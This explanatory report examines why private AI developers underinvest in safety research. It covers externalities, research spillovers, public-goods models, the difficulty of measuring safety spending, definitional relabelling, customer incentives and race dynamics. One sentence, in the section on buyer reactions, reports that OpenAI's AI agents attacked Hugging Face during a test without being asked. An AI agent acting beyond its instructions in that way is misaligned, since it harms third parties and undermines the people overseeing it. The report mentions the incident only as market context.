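# Incentives for private AI developers to invest in safety research that benefits everyone

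## Why would a private developer pay for less safety research than society needs?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay much of the cost of research into how those models could cause harm and how to prevent it. But their rivals can use much of what they learn, and the public benefits from any accident the research prevents. A company that pays the whole cost of something but gets only part of the benefit will usually buy too little of it. This is an old problem in economics, and most of the possible remedies are old too: grants and tax credits, prizes, pooled funds, liability for damage, insurance, and legal requirements. Any of them can succeed in one way and fail in another. For example, a developer may spend more but publish nothing, or publish findings that its rivals do not use. Spending, shared knowledge and harm can change independently,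 so we cannot infer much about one from evidence about another.

Safety research is work that finds ways to prevent AI systems from causing harm. For example, if a team works out how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, any developer could use the method. This differs from applying a known precaution, such as running an established set of tests on next month's release, which protects only that release. Precautions can be scarcer than research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement on what the field should study, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

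Trout (2025), writing from a company that sells insurance for AI systems, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much safety work makes small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Other safety work is exploratory, such as research on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, or mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Private developers have the least reason to fund exploratory work, because most of its cost comes up front and other firms can use the results.

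### Harm that falls on other people

One reason a private developer would pay for too little safety research is that its product can harm people who didn't buy it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the textbook argument that, in a well-functioning market, buyers who know how dangerous a product is pay less for a dangerous one, so the manufacturer invests the right amount in safety to protect its revenue. This argument depends on the victims being the buyers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it.

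AI systems can cause many harms that fall on third parties. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so thinly that no victim could trace them to one company. Some disasters would be so large that the developer could not pay for the damage. Because a company can lose at most what it owns, it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that because many potential harms fall on third parties, companies may lack sufficient reason to invest in research that would reduce them.

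Buyers may also misjudge the risks to themselves. Askell and colleagues compare AI models with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot inspect. Still, in a review of the economic literature on accidents, Trout finds that market forces often support or even replace liability when a product injures its own users, but do much less when it injures somebody else.

Competition for leadership makes matters worse, because a rival may get ahead while a developer spends time on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers, each choosing how much computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Faster progress raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each developer counts only its own third of that loss. With inputs that make the racing developers finish a critical period of development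 in 18 months, a common rule that counted the losses of all three would extend it to 69 months. The extra danger comes partly from the uncounted harm and partly from the contest for first place, and the split depends on which of the two Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe probability if the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that risk is 25 per cent. The uncounted harm accounts for the rest. The 75 and 25 per cent risks are scenario inputs, not estimates of real risk, and Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the result is about speed and only indirectly about research budgets. It does suggest that making developers count the full harm of an accident would leave a large part of the problem in place.

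The argument so far assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, as a worst case, and do not believe it. The people who run and work at AI companies often care a great deal about what their products do. Their concern can lead companies to fund more safety research than profit alone would justify, but nothing ensures that the increase matches the shortfall.

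### Findings that rivals can use without paying

Even a developer that paid for all the harm its own systems caused would undervalue safety research, because it would ignore what its findings are worth to everyone else.

A public good, such as clean air, is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot easily be excluded. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety fits this definition only in part. The inputs to safety research are private goods, because a researcher hired or data centre rented by one laboratory is unavailable to another. But the resulting knowledge can be shared, so ten developers can use a robustness technique as easily as one. A company can keep a technique secret for a while or claim intellectual property in it, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such advances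 to reach the rest of the field eventually, partly because AI researchers often post papers and code openly.

When one firm's research benefits others who did not pay for it, the benefit is called a spillover. The prospect of spillovers encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies invest less in invention than is best for society because others can copy the results. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that frontier developers be required to release small versions of their models, applies his argument to AI. Trout adds, from the theory of industrial competition, that a safety project costs the same whatever the company's market share, so each company earns less from the same research as more competitors divide the sales.

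Nobody has measured the gap between the private and social returns to AI safety research, but there are good estimates for industrial research in general. One company's research affects other companies in two opposite ways: it teaches them something, and it takes their customers. If the second effect were larger, firms might be doing too much research, as in an arms race. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects by measuring whether firms patent in the same technical fields, which makes them likely to learn from one another, and whether they sell in the same industries, which makes them likely to take one another's sales. This works because many pairs of firms are close in one sense and distant in the other. To establish cause, the paper uses changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered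 the price of research for reasons unconnected with any firm's prospects. The learning effect was much larger, and society's gross return on research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) uses data on 1,985 American firms up to 2015 and estimates that additional research returns 58 per cent to society and 14 per cent to the firm doing it. Spillovers were as large in the last decade of the data as in the 1980s. Other methods also find high social returns. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy, 2025) reports an average of 67 per cent for all American research, public and private, and shows that this is consistent with about 55 per cent for private research and 140 to 210 per cent for public research outside defence. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2026) also finds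 the range for public research, which comes from the same researchers' earlier work, broadly in line with the evidence on private research.

The size of the gap between private and social returns is more disputed than its existence. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, object that the standard method treats all knowledge that moves between firms as free, when firms license some of it for a fee. Once they count those payments, the private return rises and the gap shrinks. In the University of Groningen's article of the same title (2022), Arqué-Castells says that gains from trade in technology explain about 10 per cent of total revenue in their sample. How much this matters for safety depends on whether developers sell their safety findings. A developer could recover some of its spending on a monitoring tool by licensing it to rivals, but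 not by posting the method online.

The gap may be wider for safety research than for research in general. Studies of private research use companies' market value, patents and productivity, none of which include the benefit of preventing harm to strangers. This doesn't show how much wider the gap might be, so it doesn't justify applying the four-to-one ratio to AI safety. The closest thing to direct evidence is a survey of expert opinion. Trout reports that 70 per cent of the machine-learning experts surveyed said safety research should have more or much more priority, but they were not asked who should pay for it.

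### One discovery, many careless hands

The harm from free-riding depends on how individual contributions to a public good combine. In the standard theory, they add together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does.

A research discovery is close to a best-shot good. Once one laboratory has found a reliable way to verify that a model will stay within set limits, a second adds little by finding it again. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances in formal verification and robustness in this class. Safe practice can be closer to a weakest-link good. If four developers can each build a model that helps attackers break into hospital networks, and three of them withhold it, the fourth can undo their restraint by releasing its own.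 Safe practice doesn't fit the weakest-link category exactly, since many AI harms add up across companies.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall furthest short under best-shot and that the shortfall is much milder under weakest-link. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives a compact version of the mathematics, with computer security in mind. Let developer *i* choose an effort *x*ᵢ, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and let a working system be worth *v*ᵢ to it. The probability *P* that the system works depends on the effort that counts: the sum, the maximum or the minimum. Each developer maximises

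*P*·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Suppose there are *n* identical developers, and *v* and *c* both equal 1. Under best-shot, one developer does the work and stops when another unit of effort would benefit it by only as much as the effort costs, where *P*′ = 1. The group would want it to continue until *nP*′ = 1, because all *n* benefit from its effort. With four developers, the one doing the work stops when another dollar of effort would still bring the group four dollars. Under weakest-link, raising the minimum requires all *n* to work harder, so the group's cost and benefit both rise *n*-fold. The group's condition is *nP*′ = *n*, which is the same as each developer's own condition, *P*′ = 1.

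Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play contribution games under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

Developers may still invest too little in safe practice, because the reassuring result requires them to be identical. Varian shows that when their costs differ, the developer with the least to gain per dollar of effort sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to exceed it. Even identical developers can get stuck at a low level, since none of them gains by being more careful than the least careful one. The algebra also includes only benefits to the developers themselves. If the public bears most of the harm, each developer does less than society needs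 under every rule.

### Four developers and one project

Suppose four developers could all use the results of a $12 million safety project. The project would cut the expected harm from each developer's systems (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) by $10 million. Society would gain $40 million for $12 million, so the project should go ahead.

Suppose that without liability, each developer bears $2 million of the $10 million in losses it causes, through lost customers and repairs, and outsiders bear the other $8 million. Under full liability, the developer must compensate the outsiders, so it bears all $10 million. The table gives one developer's net gain from each choice, in millions of dollars.

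| Choice | Without liability | Under full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the whole 12 alone | 2 − 12 = −10 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Pay an equal share of 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Let the other three pay | 2 | 10 |

No developer pays for the project alone, even when it is legally liable for all the harm its systems cause. Liability makes the developer count only the benefit of 10 from preventing harm by its own systems. The remaining benefit of 30 goes to its rivals and the people their systems would have harmed, and no court will credit the developer for it.

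Sharing the cost does not help without liability either. If four developers would each save $2 million from a $12 million project, their combined saving is only $8 million, so they would turn it down even if they trusted one another completely. With liability, each would save $10 million, which is too little to justify funding the project alone but enough to justify paying a $3 million share. Each developer then has a reason to free-ride. If it pays its share, it ends up $7 million ahead, but if it can persuade the other three to pay $4 million each, it ends up $10 million ahead. The other three still gain $6 million each, so the project can go ahead without its contribution. All four developers can reason this way, and if they all do, the project goes unfunded.

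The table also implies that a government would have to offer one developer a subsidy of more than $10 million without liability, or more than $2 million with it, to persuade it to do the project alone. Both amounts are small compared with the $40 million of harm the project would prevent if the developer shared the result. If the developer kept the result to itself, the project would cost $12 million and prevent only $10 million of harm, so society would be better off without it.

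Sharing a safety finding may not be enough to get it used. Suppose that building the finding into a model costs each developer a further $3 million. A rival would save $10 million by doing so if it faced liability, but only $2 million otherwise, so without liability it won't use the finding even if it is free. A research subsidy would then increase spending and spread knowledge, but it wouldn't reduce harm until something else gave developers a reason to use that knowledge.

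### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work brings in enough revenue to continue without outside support. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clear example, because customers want models that behave well. Trout notes that firms have refined it extensively and still build their leading systems around it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that competing companies that build products on a supplier's language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because others collect part of the value of its investment.

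Suppose the project in the example also brings the developer that runs it $11 million in extra sales. Even without liability, the developer would then gain $13 million from a project that costs $12 million, so it would go ahead on its own. A grant would pay for research that was going to happen anyway, so its additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of an incentive, would be zero.

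The objection is right about such projects, and a funder may have trouble identifying them. Blomquist and colleagues list kinds of safety work that are clearly distinct from making models more capable, including monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. Improvements in reliability, however, make models both safer and more capable, so a company can easily describe ordinary product development as safety research. But the objection applies only to safety work that increases sales. Trout doubts that work against rare catastrophes gives a company a dependable advantage over its competitors, because such risks are so uncertain.

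Profitable safety work can also be the hardest to share. If the $11 million comes from being safer than the competition, the developer earns it only while the finding stays secret, and the other three developers' $30 million of harm continues. Forcing the developer to publish may not solve this. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating AI safety as a public good could discourage private investment, since companies would expect to bear the costs and give away the results. A developer that knew in advance it must publish would no longer expect the $11 million. It would not start the project, because it would gain only $2 million from research that costs $12 million.

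## How much do AI developers spend on safety research today?

No frontier developer is known to publish its annual spending on safety research as a separate figure. The closest thing is an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

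It is hard to judge how much safety spending an incentive adds without knowing how much developers spent before it. If a subsidised developer reports spending $200 million on safety research, the subsidy might have caused all of that spending or none of it. Similarly, if a law required developers to spend a minimum share on safety, the regulator could not tell which companies already complied. Outsiders can try to estimate existing spending from company accounts, computing power, staff numbers or publications, but each leaves out something important.

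### Company accounts

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, its money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can afford a lot of safety research, but these figures don't show how much it does.

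The prospectus helps explain why safety spending is hard to isolate. It describes Anthropic's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The same chips can train a new model one day and test it for deception the next, so there is no separate bill for safety. Gan finds that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, but that share combines safety research with everything else the company does internally. For the safety figure in the paper's own model, Gan assumes 5 per cent.

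Figures for other companies don't show safety spending either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that AI companies rarely disclose how they allocate computing power. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of models it released. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. This presumably includes safety experiments, but the estimate has no separate category for them. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed research computing bills of $141 million and $216 million respectively over a year when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu could divide these bills only into final training runs and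 everything else.

### Computing power

Anthropic's 6 per cent is more informative than anything in the accounts, but it covers only 13 to 20 July 2026, a period so short that one large experiment could change the share a lot. Anthropic also decided for itself which work counted as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post behind the estimate, that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them enough access to monitor such figures.

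The estimate does allow a rough calculation in dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 73 per cent of that went to research and development, and 6 per cent of the research portion went to safety, then safety computing cost about $440 million in the quarter:

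$10 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.44 billion.

This is only a guess at the order of magnitude. It treats one week as typical and counts everything that did not serve customers as research. Like any measure based on computing power, it also leaves out salaries and grants to outside researchers. Some valuable safety work, such as thinking through how an attacker might misuse a model, needs very little computing power.

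Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount rises, because total spending is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's spending on cloud computing rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. If Anthropic had halved the share of this spending that went to safety, it would still have spent about a third more on safety in 2025. Observers could easily have credited that increase to an incentive introduced that year.

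### Staff and independent ratings

Counting safety researchers would include the work that needs few chips. But people move between projects, companies use job titles differently, and a large team may get little done if it cannot run its experiments.

The best-known independent ratings of AI developers offer some evidence about safety teams but none about safety budgets. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That suggests xAI spends close to nothing on safety research, but such evidence can't show whether another developer spends 5 or 10 per cent. The previous edition (2025) credits Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research" but gives no amount.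 Its 35 indicators include technical safety research and support for outside researchers, but not spending.

The ratings also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the seven reviewers worked largely from public material, supplemented by a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. A secretive company that spent heavily on safety could therefore score worse than an open one that spent little.

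### Counting publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure the share of AI companies' research that is about safety, using what they publish. The sample was 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to Gemini, Google's language model, and asked for the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company showing how the safety share changed over time.

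Finke reports trends rather than a single percentage for each company. OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling. Finke calls Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise in the data, given the company's reputation for safety. One possible explanation is that Anthropic did as much safety research as before while its product teams began to publish more.

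The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke also warns against comparing the companies, because listing a paper in an index takes less effort than putting a post on a company's website, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. In a cross-posted version of the study, Finke adds that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

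Readers of that version found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed, so the fall may partly reflect where the company posts. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. That reader also said developers rarely publish the work that makes their leading models more capable. If so, the count misses much of the non-safety work, and the published share probably overstates safety's share of all research on those models.

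Publications do have one advantage over the other measures, which is that they record findings other people can use.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In 2023 OpenAI made the most specific public promise of this kind. It created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. As Gan reports, it pledged to devote to this work, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the pledge more broadly, as 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget.

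The difference became large as OpenAI grew. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, for the team throughout, the team's share would have fallen from 20 per cent at the end of 2023 to 7 per cent a year later and 2 per cent by the end of 2025. The promised amount may have been larger, since "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share fell sharply.

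OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the announcement, and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute allocation had never come close to 20 per cent. Because the pledge set a total for four years and no minimum for any one year, an outsider could not have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it.

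### Pledges in 2026

Anthropic's 6 per cent figure is a measurement, not a promise. EconoTimes reports that the company discussed reserving resources for safety work as one example of how such figures might be used. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ratings, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

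The most detailed disclosure plans come from outside the companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random, weighted by the computing power they used. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial disclosures.

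Dean and Larsen propose that developers then move computing power away from making models more capable. In their example, that work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the total. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent in the blog version of the proposal. These figures illustrate the proposed policy, and no company has promised to meet them. But regular reports under a stated definition would have shown how much computing power the OpenAI team was getting, which the company's pledge left open.

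### What counts as safety?

Every figure so far depends on which work someone decided to include. *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 per cent tax credit covering eight areas, among them data privacy, governance, protection against hackers, and research on how people work with AI. Dean and Larsen define safety work much more narrowly, classing as capabilities work anything that makes models even slightly more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026) favour a strict rule in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* because companies may reframe their activities to get around a limit. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work.

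Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure can show how much the choice matters. Of every 100 units of computing power, their imaginary developer uses 64 for capabilities research and 4 for research that does little to advance capabilities. It uses another 4 to run classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, a form of content filtering. The remaining 28 serve customers or sit idle.

We count the 4 units of non-capabilities research as safety research. The example does not break down the 64 units of capabilities research, so we assume, for illustration, that they include 2 for security work, such as protecting the model from theft, and 10 for the routine training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table adds each activity in turn.

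| What the developer counts as safety | Units | Share of all computing power | Share of research computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research only | 4 | 4% | 6% |
| Also security | 6 | 6% | 9% |
| Also content filtering | 10 | 10% | 14% |
| Also routine model training | 20 | 20% | 28% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the 68 units of research, or of 72 units if the developer also counts content filtering as research. The same developer could report 4 per cent or 28 per cent without changing how it uses its chips. The higher figure would be close to the one-third of research budgets that, as Gan notes, Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024.

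Most of the additions are known precautions, not research. Inventing a better classifier is research, but running an existing one is a precaution, and so is most routine training. The 4 units are not quite right either, because Dean and Larsen's rule would exclude the original research on reinforcement learning from human feedback on the grounds that it made models more useful as well as safer. The 4 units could also include product development unrelated to safety.

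Auditors can check whether a company has followed a definition, but a small safety share leaves them little room for error. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error in these disclosures to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to game them. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, the error could be larger than the whole safety share in their example.

A subsidy would give developers a financial incentive to change how they define safety research. The tax credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* applies only to spending above the previous year's level, a rule meant to avoid paying for research already under way. If the developer in the table used the narrowest definition one year and the broadest the next, it would appear to have added 16 units of safety research without adding any. Reporting existing activity under a new name to qualify for a reward or meet a requirement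 is called relabelling. To guard against it, a government would have to set the definition and collect at least a year of figures under it before announcing any reward.

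## Do customers, reputation and competition push developers towards safety?

Customers, reputation and competition give developers good reasons to prevent faults that buyers notice, but weaker reasons to study rare disasters. Competition to build the most capable model can also lead developers to take less care.

### What business customers will pay for

Developers sell access to their models to businesses that build products on them. Tsoy models a market in which one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots use its model to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can pay the developer for a safer model or train the model further on its own data.

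The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each business bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business chooses how much further safety training to do.
4. The businesses compete, each choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the businesses money but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer invests in safety only because businesses will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

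Each unit that a business sells costs it

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ʳ)ᵝ.

Here *a* is what the unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The developer trains the model on *n* safety examples, and the business adds *k* of its own. The developer's examples are less relevant to any one business, so an exponent *r* between 0 and 1 reduces their effect. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as training grows. If *b* is $4 and β is ½, preventable accidents add $4 to the cost of each unit when the total in brackets is 1, $2 when it is 4, and $1 when it is 16, so each further dollar saved takes more training than the last.

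A business that cuts its accident costs earns more on each sale and takes sales from its rivals. The sales it takes add to its own profit but not to the industry's, so businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. For example, suppose four businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is again ½. By Tsoy's formulas, a given cost saving is worth twice as much to the business that makes it as to the industry, and total safety training is 59 per cent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

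This is too much only from the industry's point of view, because consumers also gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. If we count their gain, the best level in this example is about 8 per cent higher than the one the businesses choose. With closer substitutes, businesses can exceed this level too, but Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always mean more safety, because when another business enters the market, each one sells less and so has less reason to pay for its own training.

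The developer has a different problem, since it may not recover the cost of training that benefits its customers. Suppose it could do $5 million of extra training that would save each of the four businesses $2 million of training they would otherwise do themselves. The total saving is $8 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the developer has only enough bargaining power to capture half of each saving, it collects $4 million in extra fees and loses $1 million. The four businesses would gain by covering its costs together, but each negotiates separately, so the deal doesn't happen.

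In this example the products end up just as safe, because each business tops up the developer's training to the same total. Safety can suffer when the developer does so much training that businesses do none, because nobody then makes up for what the developer leaves out. A legal minimum never lowers safety investment in Tsoy's model, but weak rules can backfire in a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues.

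Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Its cost formula suits small, frequent errors, which become rarer in a predictable way as developers add training data, but nobody can estimate that relationship for a disaster that has never happened. The safety training in the model is also mostly a known precaution rather than research, and the model has no rival developer who could copy a new method. So it helps explain why chatbots are usually polite and refuse dangerous requests, but it gives little reason to expect customers to pay for research on whether AI models are deceiving their developers.

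### Do buyers reward safety?

Anthropic has made safety part of its commercial strategy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he wants AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff or customers to it.

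The best evidence that these pressures push developers towards safety concerns hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers only sometimes have a similar effect.

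This account comes from an executive with an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts how much the recruits' reasons reveal. Recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to them. But rivals who made that mistake would still have a reason to copy the practices.

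At least one AI developer has publicly followed a rival's safety commitment. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Competition for staff may not be why OpenAI followed, since both companies were under pressure at the time, partly because an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about AI. The commitments also may not lead to more safety research, because evaluators can check that a company keeps its promises without adding to its research.

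Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can also lose customers because of its principles. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm", and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the company may have doubted that investors would welcome those sacrifices.

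Customers seem to have cared less about a safety failure at OpenAI in 2026 than about having a better model. During a test that July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Yet Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He attributes this mostly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the attack, so we can't conclude that customers ignored it.

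OpenAI may have made another kind of sacrifice, since it said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

Investors have had one clear chance to react to a costly safety decision, when Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors evidently did not panic, but they may have liked the announcement's call for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. One morning's price is also weak evidence, because the shares had fallen below $83 the week before.

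Leading by example also has a downside. Amodei says a race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then copy both Anthropic's safety practices and its rush towards more powerful AI. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how much safety developers give up when they race.

### Trading safety for speed

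*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

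Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n* if there are *n* teams, and in that case its chance of disaster is now higher by ε. This costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

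*s* = µ/(*en*),

and a team takes full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. More rivals mean less safety, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win.

Now let µ be 2 and *e* be 1, so that a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The formulas for two and five teams give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
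|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut precautions to stay in the race. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If *e* is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes full precautions.

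The chance of disaster is lower if teams mind losing less. With *e* at 0.5 and all capabilities public, it is 23 per cent for two teams and 45 per cent for five.

Adding rivals can sometimes make the race safer. Suppose capability matters much more than cutting corners, with µ at 10 and *e* back at 1, and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 1.3 per cent with two teams but 0.5 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Gan finds that the effect of adding developers also varies in the model of three AI developers. If the total danger at any shared speed stays the same however many developers there are, each one races harder as more join. If each new developer adds its own danger, they may each slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

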